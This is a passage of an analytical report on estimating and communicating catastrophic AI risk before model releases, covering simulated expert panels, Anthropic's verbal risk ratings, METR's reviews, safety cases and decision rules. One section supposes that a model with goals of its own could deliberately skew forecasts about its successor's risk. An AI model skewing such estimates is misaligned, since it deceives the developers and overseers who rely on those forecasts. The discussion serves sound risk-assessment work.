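4. Each model also forecasts the top score on the index six months ahead, then forecasts the risks again on the assumption that the score turns out higher or lower than its median forecast.

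The next table shows the median forecasts from September 10 for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. It also shows the answers the institute's regular expert panel gave to a similar question in May and June.

| Deadline | AIRO | Median human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | Not given |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

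Nobody knows yet which column is more accurate. The two may not be independent, because the models' answers draw on online research, which could have included the experts' forecasts.

For 2050, the four models' estimates ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so both of those must have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. Opus 5 was therefore far below the other three, which were fairly close together, and the median would still have been 6% if Opus 5 had answered 0.01%. All four models come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the panel is less varied than "one model per family" suggests.

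The models' median forecast for the top index score on March 10, 2027, was 176. When each model instead assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, its forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That would raise a forecast of 0.47% to about 0.67%. The assumed score reflects progress across the whole industry, so the factor doesn't measure how much one company's release would add to the risk.

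### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz's Scalable Delphi uses a language model for every role in a Delphi study. Five copies of the model act as the experts, each with a persona such as a malware analyst, a former intelligence officer or a compliance specialist, and another copy acts as the facilitator. The final estimate is usually the mean of the experts' answers, or the median for highly skewed quantities.

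Quantities such as an attacker's chance of success have no known true value, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panel on a quantity that does. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a hacking benchmark and had the panel estimate it from the other agents' results. On three benchmarks, panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other agents' average. The estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. The panelists' ranges were much less reliable, containing the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

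A good estimator should also get worse when it loses relevant evidence. When the names of the agents and the benchmark were removed, the correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on a larger benchmark, CyberGym. Guessing near the average of the visible scores produces a negative correlation, because hiding a high score lowers that average. Restoring the agents' names brought back most of the accuracy, while describing the benchmark hardly helped. The panels apparently relied on what they knew about named AI products. They would have no such knowledge of an unreleased model, so these results may overstate how accurate the method would be for a developer assessing one.

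Lorenz and Fritz then repeated studies that human experts had already done. One was the workshop on five hacking puzzles, where the two human groups ended up 16.6 points apart on average. GPT-5.1's panel came within 5 points of the more worried group, and Opus 4.1's was 12.8 points away. When the human groups disagree this much, a simulated panel can agree with one of them and still be wrong. In a repeat of a study on melting ice sheets, both simulated panels' estimates for 2050 under strong warming were about half the human median.

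Perhaps the method's best feature is that an analyst can easily investigate a strange answer. In a ransomware study, the briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and a payment of $550,000 by those who do. The question was about the payment by those who pay, but most of the simulated experts started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the ambiguity by reading the models' reasoning, then reworded the question and ran it again, which would have required reconvening the panel if the experts had been people. After the rewording, GPT-5.1's estimates stayed within 6% of the human median.

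### Simulated experts in the cyber risk models

In the comparison on ransomware against small firms, Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. But the simulated experts gave much lower estimates for open-ended quantities, which was enough to make their totals much lower too. If their estimates of the number of attackers and the damage per attack are both 70% lower, the product is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the human figure.

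The simulated experts' estimates also varied less than the humans' did. Their risk estimates were sometimes lower for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the prompt stated that it could solve all the easier ones too. Lorenz and Fritz found the same split between probabilities and counts, but in their study Opus 4.1's estimates of uplift on counts were higher than the humans' when the AI was very capable. A developer therefore can't correct the simulated counts by multiplying them all by a fixed number.

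### Five personas, one model

Giving the same model different personas adds little independence, far less than using different models. In the repeated ransomware study, two personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points per task in the first round, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After the panelists saw the summary, these gaps were 0.5 and 4.4 points.

If the errors of any two panelists have a correlation of *r*, averaging *n* of them is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

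n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If simulated panelists' errors had a correlation of 0.8, a figure chosen for illustration, five panelists would provide as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred would provide about the same. Using models from different companies helps, but they were trained on much of the same text and probably share some errors. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round estimates and the disagreement between models, because the final spread within a panel is too narrow.

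Human experts also share sources and misread questions, but one person's misreading usually affects only one answer. In each simulated panel, four of the five experts made the same mistake about the ransom. The easiest precaution is to ask each question in several wordings. If a panel gives the example event 0.5% in one wording and 3% in another with the same meaning, the developer should report both and look for the cause. The developer should be more cautious about instructing a model to adopt a viewpoint. Institute staff told Astral Codex Ten that a model asked to forecast as a believer in fast AI progress raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what that view implies.

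Neither precaution makes up for the lack of resolved forecasting questions about catastrophes. A track record on elections and share prices is weak evidence for a model's 0.47% estimate of catastrophic risk, about as weak as it would be for a superforecaster's.

### When a model judges its own release

In the nine cyber models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the experts, and its own score on Cybench helped define the "best AI of October 2025". It was therefore estimating how much damage attackers could do with a tool about as capable as itself. Its estimates were lower than the humans', though there is no evidence that self-interest was the reason. The same concern would apply if a developer asked its current model about the release of the next one, and the developer would also have money at stake.

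Jackson and colleagues call this problem epistemic circularity. A model and its successor probably share blind spots, so the model's forecast gives no weight to an attack that neither can identify. A model might also deliberately skew its estimates if it has goals of its own and recognises what the forecast is for. This second danger is speculative, but it would be odd for a release review to assume it away when the review is supposed to catch such models.

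The more ordinary worry is that a developer under pressure could rerun the model until it likes the answer, since reruns cost almost nothing. If each run independently has a 50% chance of giving an estimate below the company's limit, the chance of getting at least one such estimate in five runs is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. The developer should fix the model version, the wording and the number of runs beforehand, and log every result.

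In the models' defence, employees also have a stake in the release, and it is easy to wipe a model's memory and ask again with the company's name removed, which nobody can do with an employee. The results below are invented. Each panel estimates the example event twice, once from the real briefing and once from a copy that attributes the model to a fictional company.

| Model behind the panel | Real developer named | Fictional developer named |
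|---|---|---|
| The developer's current model | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| An open-weight model from another company | 1.3% | 1.4% |

If the gap in the first row persisted over many runs, the developer should drop its own model from the panel. Finding no gap would be only mildly reassuring, because the test can't detect a blind spot that affects both columns equally, and a capable model might recognise its successor from the test results alone.

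Using other companies' models is the better safeguard. A developer may not want to send confidential test results to a rival, but it can run an open-weight model on its own computers. In Lorenz and Fritz's benchmark tests, the open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 did about as well as GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, so using an independent model need not reduce accuracy much.

Jackson and colleagues favour combining simulated estimates with human oversight, partly because policymakers may not accept a machine's judgement even when it is accurate. For the example event, it would be sensible to run simulated panels first, to find ambiguous questions and see which inputs change the result most. Human experts could then spend their limited time on those inputs, above all the number of attackers and the cost of an attack, and give their own estimates before seeing the simulated ones.

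## Stating the estimate and having it reviewed

A release committee that estimates a 0.9% probability for the example event still has to report the figure to a board, a regulator or the public, and outsiders need a way to check it. Frontier model developers have so far mostly published their estimates in words instead of numbers.

### What developers publish

Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, rated four catastrophic risks, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the main model under review.

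| Risk | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model with access to an organisation's systems | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic describes all four risks as "low" just after its version of this table. A reader can guess that "very low but not negligible" means a higher risk than "very low", but not whether the risk is two or a hundred times as high.

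*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the misalignment risk from the company's models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the risk had risen but was still in the same category. The system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 then rated the risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body, until Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on June 25. Someone would probably have caught the error sooner if the ratings had been 1% in the summary and 0.1% in the body.

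In August the company raised the rating to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests and raised the rating because it had become less certain, though it thought its arguments "likely still support" the old one. Raising a risk rating because of uncertainty is reasonable. If staff are 90% sure that a risk is 0.1% but think there is a 10% chance that it is 5%, their average estimate is 0.59%, nearly six times the figure they consider most likely.

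The August report also corrected a rating from February. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A search found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic now rates the risk in February as "low" rather than "very low". The original rating was wrong because nobody had thought to check those platforms. Anthropic now considers it more likely that it has other problems of this kind, and a stated range should be wide enough to account for them.

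It isn't clear that these words stand for any numbers. In the changelog for its scaling policy, Anthropic promised reports that would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". A footnote in the February report gives a 50% proportional increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of a very large increase, but that could be a rise from 2% to 3% or from 0.02% to 0.03%. On automated research, thezvi quotes Anthropic's admission in the August report that it has no "consensus on a specific likelihood". The blogger doesn't think anyone has strictly defined the difference between "very low", "low" and "medium", and would be inclined to rate the misalignment risk "medium".

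Verbal estimates are also hard to combine. In August Anthropic supported its claim that one kind of hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence, two of which made it "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Suppose "unlikely" means 15%, "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and each line of evidence was assessed starting from even odds. If the four are independent, multiplying the odds gives a probability of about 0.6%. If all four rest on the same underlying evidence, the probability may be no lower than 15%, which "very unlikely" could also describe.

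OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly publish capability ratings. OpenAI assigns levels, such as GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, and describes the accompanying safeguards. Google DeepMind reports whether a model has reached one of the "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework, or a lower alert threshold. Outsiders can test a capability claim more easily than a claim that risk is "low", because the levels have written definitions. But a capability level doesn't account for how many people will attack, how well the safeguards work or how much damage an attack would do. Anthropic at least tries to cover the whole risk in its ratings.

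### How people read the words

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the office responsible, later recalled that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. A State Department official had taken the phrase to mean a much lower chance. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

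US intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) have since tied such phrases to fixed ranges.

| Phrase | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80% to 95% | 90% to 100% |
| Likely | 55% to 80% | 66% to 100% |
| Unlikely | 20% to 45% | 0% to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 5% to 20% | 0% to 10% |
| Lowest term on the scale | 1% to 5% ("almost no chance") | 0% to 1% ("exceptionally unlikely") |

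Both institutions separate likelihood from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence. For example, an analyst can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Anthropic makes a similar distinction, though without ranges, in the phrase "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

A published scale helps only if readers apply it. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested the IPCC's probability terms in 24 countries and found that readers interpreted them as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Readers' interpretations were closer to the IPCC's when each sentence gave the numerical range next to the phrase. Adam Harris and Adam Corner (2011) found that people assign a higher probability to the same phrase when the outcome is more severe. A board may therefore read "unlikely" as a higher probability in a sentence about a billion-dollar attack than in one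 about a late product launch.

Neither scale suits release decisions, because neither distinguishes between very low risks. The example event's probability of 0.9% is below the lowest range on the intelligence scale, and on the IPCC's scale it gets the same term as a risk of one in a million. European medicine leaflets use a more suitable scale, on which a "very rare" side effect affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 users and a "rare" one up to 1 in 1,000. A developer could define "low" and "very low" in the same way and print the number beside the word.

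### For and against numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to publishing such numbers when the risk is human extinction. In the essay discussed earlier, they argue that nobody has a validated method for estimating these probabilities, so an estimate of 10% is closer to a guess than to a measurement. It still looks scientific, and policymakers who would ignore a guess may defer to it. They also think a government must justify its restrictions to people who disagree with them, and that it can't do so with a probability whose basis nobody can explain.

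Verbal risk ratings are guesses too, and their errors are harder to find than those in numerical estimates. thezvi points out that Anthropic's August report rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment "low", while suggesting that its arguments might support "very low" for misalignment risk overall. If the overall rating includes engineered misalignment, the overall risk can't be lower than the risk from engineered misalignment alone. The contradiction would have been easier to see if the report had put the engineered risk at 1% and the overall risk at 0.1%.

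Numbers also let the board compare options. The example event has a probability of 0.9% under general release, and the equivalent event has a probability of 0.3% under release to vetted users. Without numbers, a developer would probably describe both as "low", and the board would not learn that restricting release to vetted users cuts the risk by two thirds.

Rounding forecasts into a few verbal categories also loses information. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded nearly 900,000 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project to seven steps, like those on the intelligence scale. The rounded forecasts were less accurate, and superforecasters' forecasts lost the most accuracy. This is good evidence for using numbers on ordinary political questions, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.3%.

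Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that a bare number can mislead, and their argument is strongest for extinction, where there are no outcomes to correct the estimate against. For the example event, it is better to publish the number along with its weaknesses. "About 0.9%, and it could easily be ten times higher or lower" is much harder to mistake for a measurement than "0.87%", and more useful than "low".

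### Belief and plausibility

Some analysts would replace the single number with an interval. The earlier ticket, which pays $100 if an event happens, has a fair price of $2 at a probability of 2%. Someone with an interval of 1% to 5% would buy it only below $1 and sell it only above $5, because they don't know enough to trade at prices in between.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends a related method called belief functions. Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Belief is the strength of the evidence for rolling a star, which is 1/6 because you have seen one star. Plausibility is what remains after you subtract the evidence against, which is 4/6 because two sides are blank. The gap between them is your ignorance about the three unseen sides. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, since one of the three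 visible sides has a star.

For a catastrophe, each expert divides 100% among certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I):

belief = C

plausibility = C + I

Suppose two experts with independent evidence do this for the example event. Their combined certainty that it will happen comes from the cases where both expect it, or where one does and the other doesn't know:

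combined C = C₁C₂ + C₁I₂ + I₁C₂

The same formula with N in place of C gives their combined certainty that it won't happen. The experts also conflict, since each has some certainty in an outcome that the other partly rules out:

conflict = C₁N₂ + N₁C₂

Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Dempster's rule removes it and scales up everything else so that the total is 100% again.

| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility |
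|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1% | 59% | 40% | 1% | 41% |
| Second expert | 4% | 36% | 60% | 4% | 64% |
| Combined, Yager's rule | 2.2% | 71.0% | 26.7% | 2.2% | 29% |
| Combined, Dempster's rule | 2.3% | 73.0% | 24.7% | 2.3% | 27% |

The combined plausibility is lower than either expert's own because each has separate evidence against the event. A board that saw only "2%" wouldn't know that the experts' evidence leaves more than a quarter of the probability unassigned to either outcome.

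Lohn thinks this could clarify the dispute between the sceptics and the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration described earlier, whose initial estimates of 0.1% and 25% differ by a factor of 250. In Lohn's method, an expert's probability is C / (C + N). Both groups could therefore have the same belief in catastrophe (C), 0.05%, if the sceptics' certainty that it wouldn't happen (N) were 49.95% and the concerned group's only 0.15%. Their whole disagreement would then be about the case against catastrophe. Lohn doubts this happened, because the two groups also gave different arguments for expecting catastrophe.

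The example also shows a weakness in the formula. The concerned group would be 99.8% ignorant, yet the formula would still give it a probability of 25%, based on the ratio between two tiny amounts of evidence. A forecaster with so little evidence would do better to start from a base rate.

Lohn concedes that the rules for combining evidence can give strange results and that analysts have had less practice with belief functions than with probabilities. Lohn mainly aims to make communication clearer and does not promise greater accuracy. Lohn also thinks ordinary probabilities are often appropriate for cyber intrusions, because intrusions are common enough to produce statistics. The developer could therefore keep its probability for the example event and also ask experts Lohn's two extra questions: how strong is the evidence that the event will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it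 won't?

### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its main claim is usually a plain statement, such as "releasing this model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk", so readers need to know how confident to be in it. In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to assess confidence in an argument that a model is too weak at hacking to help criminals much.

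The analyst breaks the main claim into smaller ones until each rests directly on evidence, such as a test result. The analyst then looks for defeaters, which are reasons a step might fail. For example, the testers may not have tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. The developer has to answer each defeater or accept it as a remaining doubt.

To put a number on the whole argument, the analyst estimates confidence in each of the lowest claims and works upwards. A cautious rule adds up the doubts:

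doubt in the main claim ≤ doubt in claim 1 + doubt in claim 2 + … + doubt in claim n

If a main claim rests on six supporting claims, each held with 95% confidence, the doubts add up to 30%, so confidence in the main claim is at least 70%. If the six claims are independent, that confidence is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. A case needs very strong evidence for every supporting claim to justify high confidence in the main one, and the 95% figures are themselves judgements.

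Barrett and colleagues found that confidence in a safety case is hard to quantify, but that trying to quantify it could improve the case. This is plausible, because someone who has to choose between 80% and 95% for a claim will look harder for what could be wrong with it. To make the estimates for the lowest-level claims easier to reproduce, they proposed a Delphi process run entirely with language models, which has the same weaknesses as the simulated panels discussed earlier. They also suggested ways to decide which defeaters to investigate first and how to report confidence to executives.

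A report needs to state both the probability of harm and, separately, how much confidence the argument for that probability deserves. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that when an argument gives a tiny probability, the chance that the argument is wrong may matter more than the result. Suppose a safety case puts a risk at one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the case has a fatal flaw, and the risk would then be 1%, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000. This is a hundred times the stated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

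The example model has strong hacking abilities, so its developer can't use the argument that Barrett and colleagues studied. It would have to argue instead that its safeguards hold, but people can keep trying to break them after the release.

### METR's review of the February report

February's "very low" rating for automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests. Anthropic asked the employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines what conclusions the survey could support.

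The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. If the developer had asked its Delphi panel this question about the example event, all five experts would have given the same answer, even though their final estimates ranged from 1% to 8%.

Five of the 16 employees initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had changed their minds on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but warned that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. Even without pressure, following up on only one kind of answer can bias a result. If three of the other 11 had also misread the question and would have switched to the more worrying answer when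 asked, nobody would have found out.

Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been 15 answers below 50% and one missing. METR also objected to the survey's wording. Its opening described the survey as a main input on "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and the key table had questions about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

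Even a neutral survey might not have produced good estimates, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced software developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

METR also found two gaps in the argument. First, AI could speed up research dangerously before it fully replaces researchers, for instance by running all the experiments while people choose the direction. Second, Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for other fields without showing that automation would become dangerous in AI research first.

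METR found the report's evidence inadequate and concluded that it would probably have disagreed with the rating based on that evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research and nobody had credibly reported the model doing so after months of public use.

That second reason is available only after a release, so a reviewer who had examined the same report beforehand could not have used it. The review also took more than seven weeks, from March 6 to April 27, so a developer that wants an outside opinion before releasing a model has to bring in the reviewer during testing.

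METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage. It also asked for more respondents, neutral wording, and details of how long each person had used the model. These changes would take little effort, and most of them apply equally to a panel estimating the example event.

### Who can block a review

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review of the February report, although it made no redactions. It could also have vetoed the October review of its August misalignment section. Jurkovic and colleagues changed some of that review's wording after the company commented, but none of their conclusions. The power to veto weakens even a favourable review, because readers can't know whether the company would have allowed an unfavourable one.

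The terms had improved by November, when METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out. METR received a private version of the report and extensive internal data. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation. Anthropic thought its research had become significantly faster but not twice as fast.

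Preparing material for a reviewer can reveal problems too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the transcripts containing its fourth break-in while gathering material for METR.

Reviewers can also make their own assessment instead of checking the developer's. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers misalignment risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A reviewer working this way can apply one standard to several companies and choose which dangers to consider, but still depends on the companies for access.

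Anthropic also had a copy of Mythos 5 review the August misalignment section. The model had access to internal documents and chat channels, and finished in 24 minutes. The Next Web reports that it disclosed its conflict of interest, described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and revealed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the risk rating. These criticisms are useful, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. But a model's review of a report on itself can't replace an outside review, for the same reasons that a developer shouldn't rely on its own model to forecast the risk of releasing the next one.

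### The Challenger estimates

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. Feynman noted that at the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

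| Risk per flight | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% |

The loss was almost 900 times as likely under the engineers' estimate. Better evidence was available before the accident. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials rejected those rockets as a reference class because they had carried no crew. They instead treated a requirement as the estimate, saying that the chance of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

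Feynman also asked three engineers and their manager to write down, separately, the chance that an engine failure would end a flight early. The engineers' answers were around 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager avoided giving a number until pressed, then gave 1 in 100,000. If the four had discussed it first, the engineers might have moved their estimates towards their manager's.

The engineers still worked for the programme, and even their estimate was probably too low. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, about 1 in 68, and later estimated that the risk in the early years had been roughly 1 in 10. Asking people who didn't have to defend the launch schedule removed one large source of error but didn't reveal every danger.

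The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets advised against flying because cold weather might stop the seals from working. Their managers overruled them, and the NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the objection. A release committee could fail in the same way if it sent its board only the pooled estimate of 0.9% and left out the policy researcher's estimate of 8% and the reasons for it.

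### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies that sign its Code of Practice to show that they comply agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. The estimate can be a probability distribution, a score such as "moderate", or a grid that combines ratings such as "unlikely" and "high impact". A company can therefore meet this part of the Code without producing a number. Signatories also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

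California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to state to what extent outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The law doesn't require a probability or an independent audit. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would be very hard to show that a claim of "very low" risk was false if the developer hadn't defined the term.

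The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's law as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own procedures could still approve a badly made estimate. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, but the Trust did not request one for the August report.

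The law therefore leaves most of the standard to developers. For the example event, a record that an outsider could check would contain:

- the full definition of the event, the release option, and the exact versions of the model and its safeguards
- the estimate as a number with a range, such as 0.9% with a range from 0.1% to 9%, and the fixed meaning of any word used alongside it
- every expert's estimate from before and after discussion, with their reasons, their financial interests and the evidence they had seen
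- the rule for pooling the estimates and the date on which the developer chose it
- the calculation, including which quantities it treats as independent and which known routes to harm it leaves out
- all the relevant test results, and a note from before the tests of what each result would do to the estimate
- objections from staff in their own words, with confirmation that the board received them
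- an outside reviewer's own estimate, made before they saw the developer's
- who paid the reviewer, what the reviewer could not see, and who could edit or block the review
- every later change to the estimate, with its date and reason, next to the figure it replaced

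## From a probability to a release decision

A board can use an estimate of harm in two main ways. It can weigh the expected harm of each release option against the benefit, or refuse any option whose risk exceeds a limit fixed beforehand. These methods can lead to different decisions from the same estimate.

### Weighing harm against benefit

Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens. A wider release is worth choosing if the benefit it adds exceeds the expected harm it adds, which gives a break-even formula:

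added probability of harm < added benefit / loss

In the example, the developer must choose between general release and release to vetted users. The simple chain of steps gave probabilities of 0.6% and 0.06%. Suppose the event would cost $5 billion on average. The benefits below are also invented.

| | General release | Vetted users only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the event | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.54 points |
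| Expected harm | $30 million | $3 million | $27 million |
| Benefit over 12 months | $100 million | $80 million | $20 million |
| Benefit minus expected harm | $70 million | $77 million | −$7 million |

General release adds $27 million of expected harm and $20 million of benefit, so the developer should restrict the model. General release raises the probability of a $5 billion harm by 0.54 percentage points, which is above the break-even increase of 0.4 percentage points ($20 million / $5 billion).

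The loss has to be an average, which can be far above the typical loss. If nine in ten such events cost $2 billion and one in ten costs $32 billion, the average is $5 billion, and the rare huge attack accounts for 64% of the expected harm. A developer that used the typical $2 billion would calculate a break-even of one percentage point and release the model to everyone.

The benefit estimate deserves as much skepticism as the probability. If the developer put the added benefit at $40 million, the calculation would favor general release. Yet that figure may come from whoever most wants to launch, even if a panel of experts spent weeks on the probability. The calculation also leaves out attacks that cause less than $1 billion in damage, and including them would weaken the case for general release.

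### Refusing anything above a limit

A risk threshold is a level of probability and severity above which the developer won't take a given action. With a threshold of 0.5% for the example event, the developer could release the model to vetted users but not to everyone. With a threshold of 1%, it could do either and would need another way to choose.

A limit on risk is useful because nobody can get past it by promising more benefit. Under the break-even formula, by contrast, a claimed benefit of $500 million would justify adding ten percentage points of risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that risk thresholds can prevent this kind of motivated reasoning and help ensure that companies act on their risk estimates. They also warn that companies might produce artificially low estimates to stay under the limit.

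However, a limit can treat estimates of 0.49% and 0.51% differently, even though no panel can tell them apart, and it can block a model whose benefits far exceed its risks. A limit on each release also doesn't cap the total risk, since small risks add up over many releases.

### When the range crosses the break-even point

The developer doesn't know that the risk is 0.6%. Suppose it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 3% under general release, and a tenth of that under restricted release.

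| Risk under general release | Added expected harm | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $4.5 million | General release |
| 0.44% | $20 million | Equal |
| 0.6% | $27 million | Vetted users only |
| 3% | $135 million | Vetted users only |

The release decision depends on which probability in the range is used. A developer that has only an interval, as with imprecise probabilities, needs a further rule to decide, such as acting on the worst plausible value. If it can assign weights to the values, it should use their weighted average and also consider how valuable more evidence would be.

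The value of information is how much a decision improves, on average, if the decision-maker learns something first. For simplicity, suppose there is an 83% chance that the risk under general release is 0.1% and a 17% chance that it is 3%, which averages about 0.6%. Without more information, the developer restricts the model. With a perfect test, the developer would have an 83% chance of learning that the risk is 0.1%, in which case it would release the model to everyone and gain $20 million − $4.5 million = $15.5 million. Otherwise it would still restrict the model and gain nothing from the test. The test is therefore worth about 0.83 × $15.5 million, or $13 million, and the developer should run it if the fee and the delay together cost less than that.

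Real tests are worth less, and some are worth nothing for the decision at hand. In the earlier two-week attack on the safeguards, the testers had a 75% chance of failing, and their failure would lower the estimate for general release from 1.7% to 0.9%. We assume that the risk with vetted users is 0.3% whatever the testers find.

| Added benefit of general release | Choice without the test | Choice if the testers fail | Value of the test |
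|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Vetted users only | Vetted users only | Nothing |
| $40 million | Vetted users only | General release | $7.5 million |

If the testers fail, general release still adds 0.6 points of risk, or $30 million of expected harm. If the added benefit is only $20 million, neither test result can change the choice, although the testers might still find a vulnerability worth fixing. If the benefit is $40 million, a failed attack makes general release better by $10 million, and the 75% chance of that result makes the expected gain $7.5 million. The developer in the forecast log, which chose general release at 0.9%, must have valued the added benefit at more than $30 million.

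### Releases that can be undone

Sometimes a developer can learn about the risk only by releasing the model. In the earlier case, the risk is either 0.1% or 3%. Suppose three months of general release would show which. If the risk turns out to be 3%, the developer again restricts access to vetted users.

In the good case, it gains $15.5 million over the year. In the bad case, a full year would have cost $135 million − $20 million = $115 million, but the developer bears only a quarter of that, about $29 million. The average is 0.83 × $15.5 million − 0.17 × $29 million, a gain of about $8 million. An irreversible general release would lose $7 million on average.

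This depends on the developer noticing the danger in time, from signs such as the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. The developer would then have to withdraw a product from paying customers. Anthropic did so in June 2026, but only under a government order.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. In the simple chain, all 20 serious attempts would then get through instead of 6, and the probability of the event would rise from 0.6% to about 2%. Compared with release to vetted users, that adds about $97 million of expected harm in the first year, and the copies would still be in circulation in the second. Open weights let anyone study the model or run it privately, but in this example those benefits would have to be worth nearly $100 million to justify the added harm. A developer considering open weights should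 also test for longer beforehand, because it can't undo the release if it finds a problem later.

### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

Other industries have set numerical limits on acceptable risk. According to Koessler and colleagues, failures in American aviation that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

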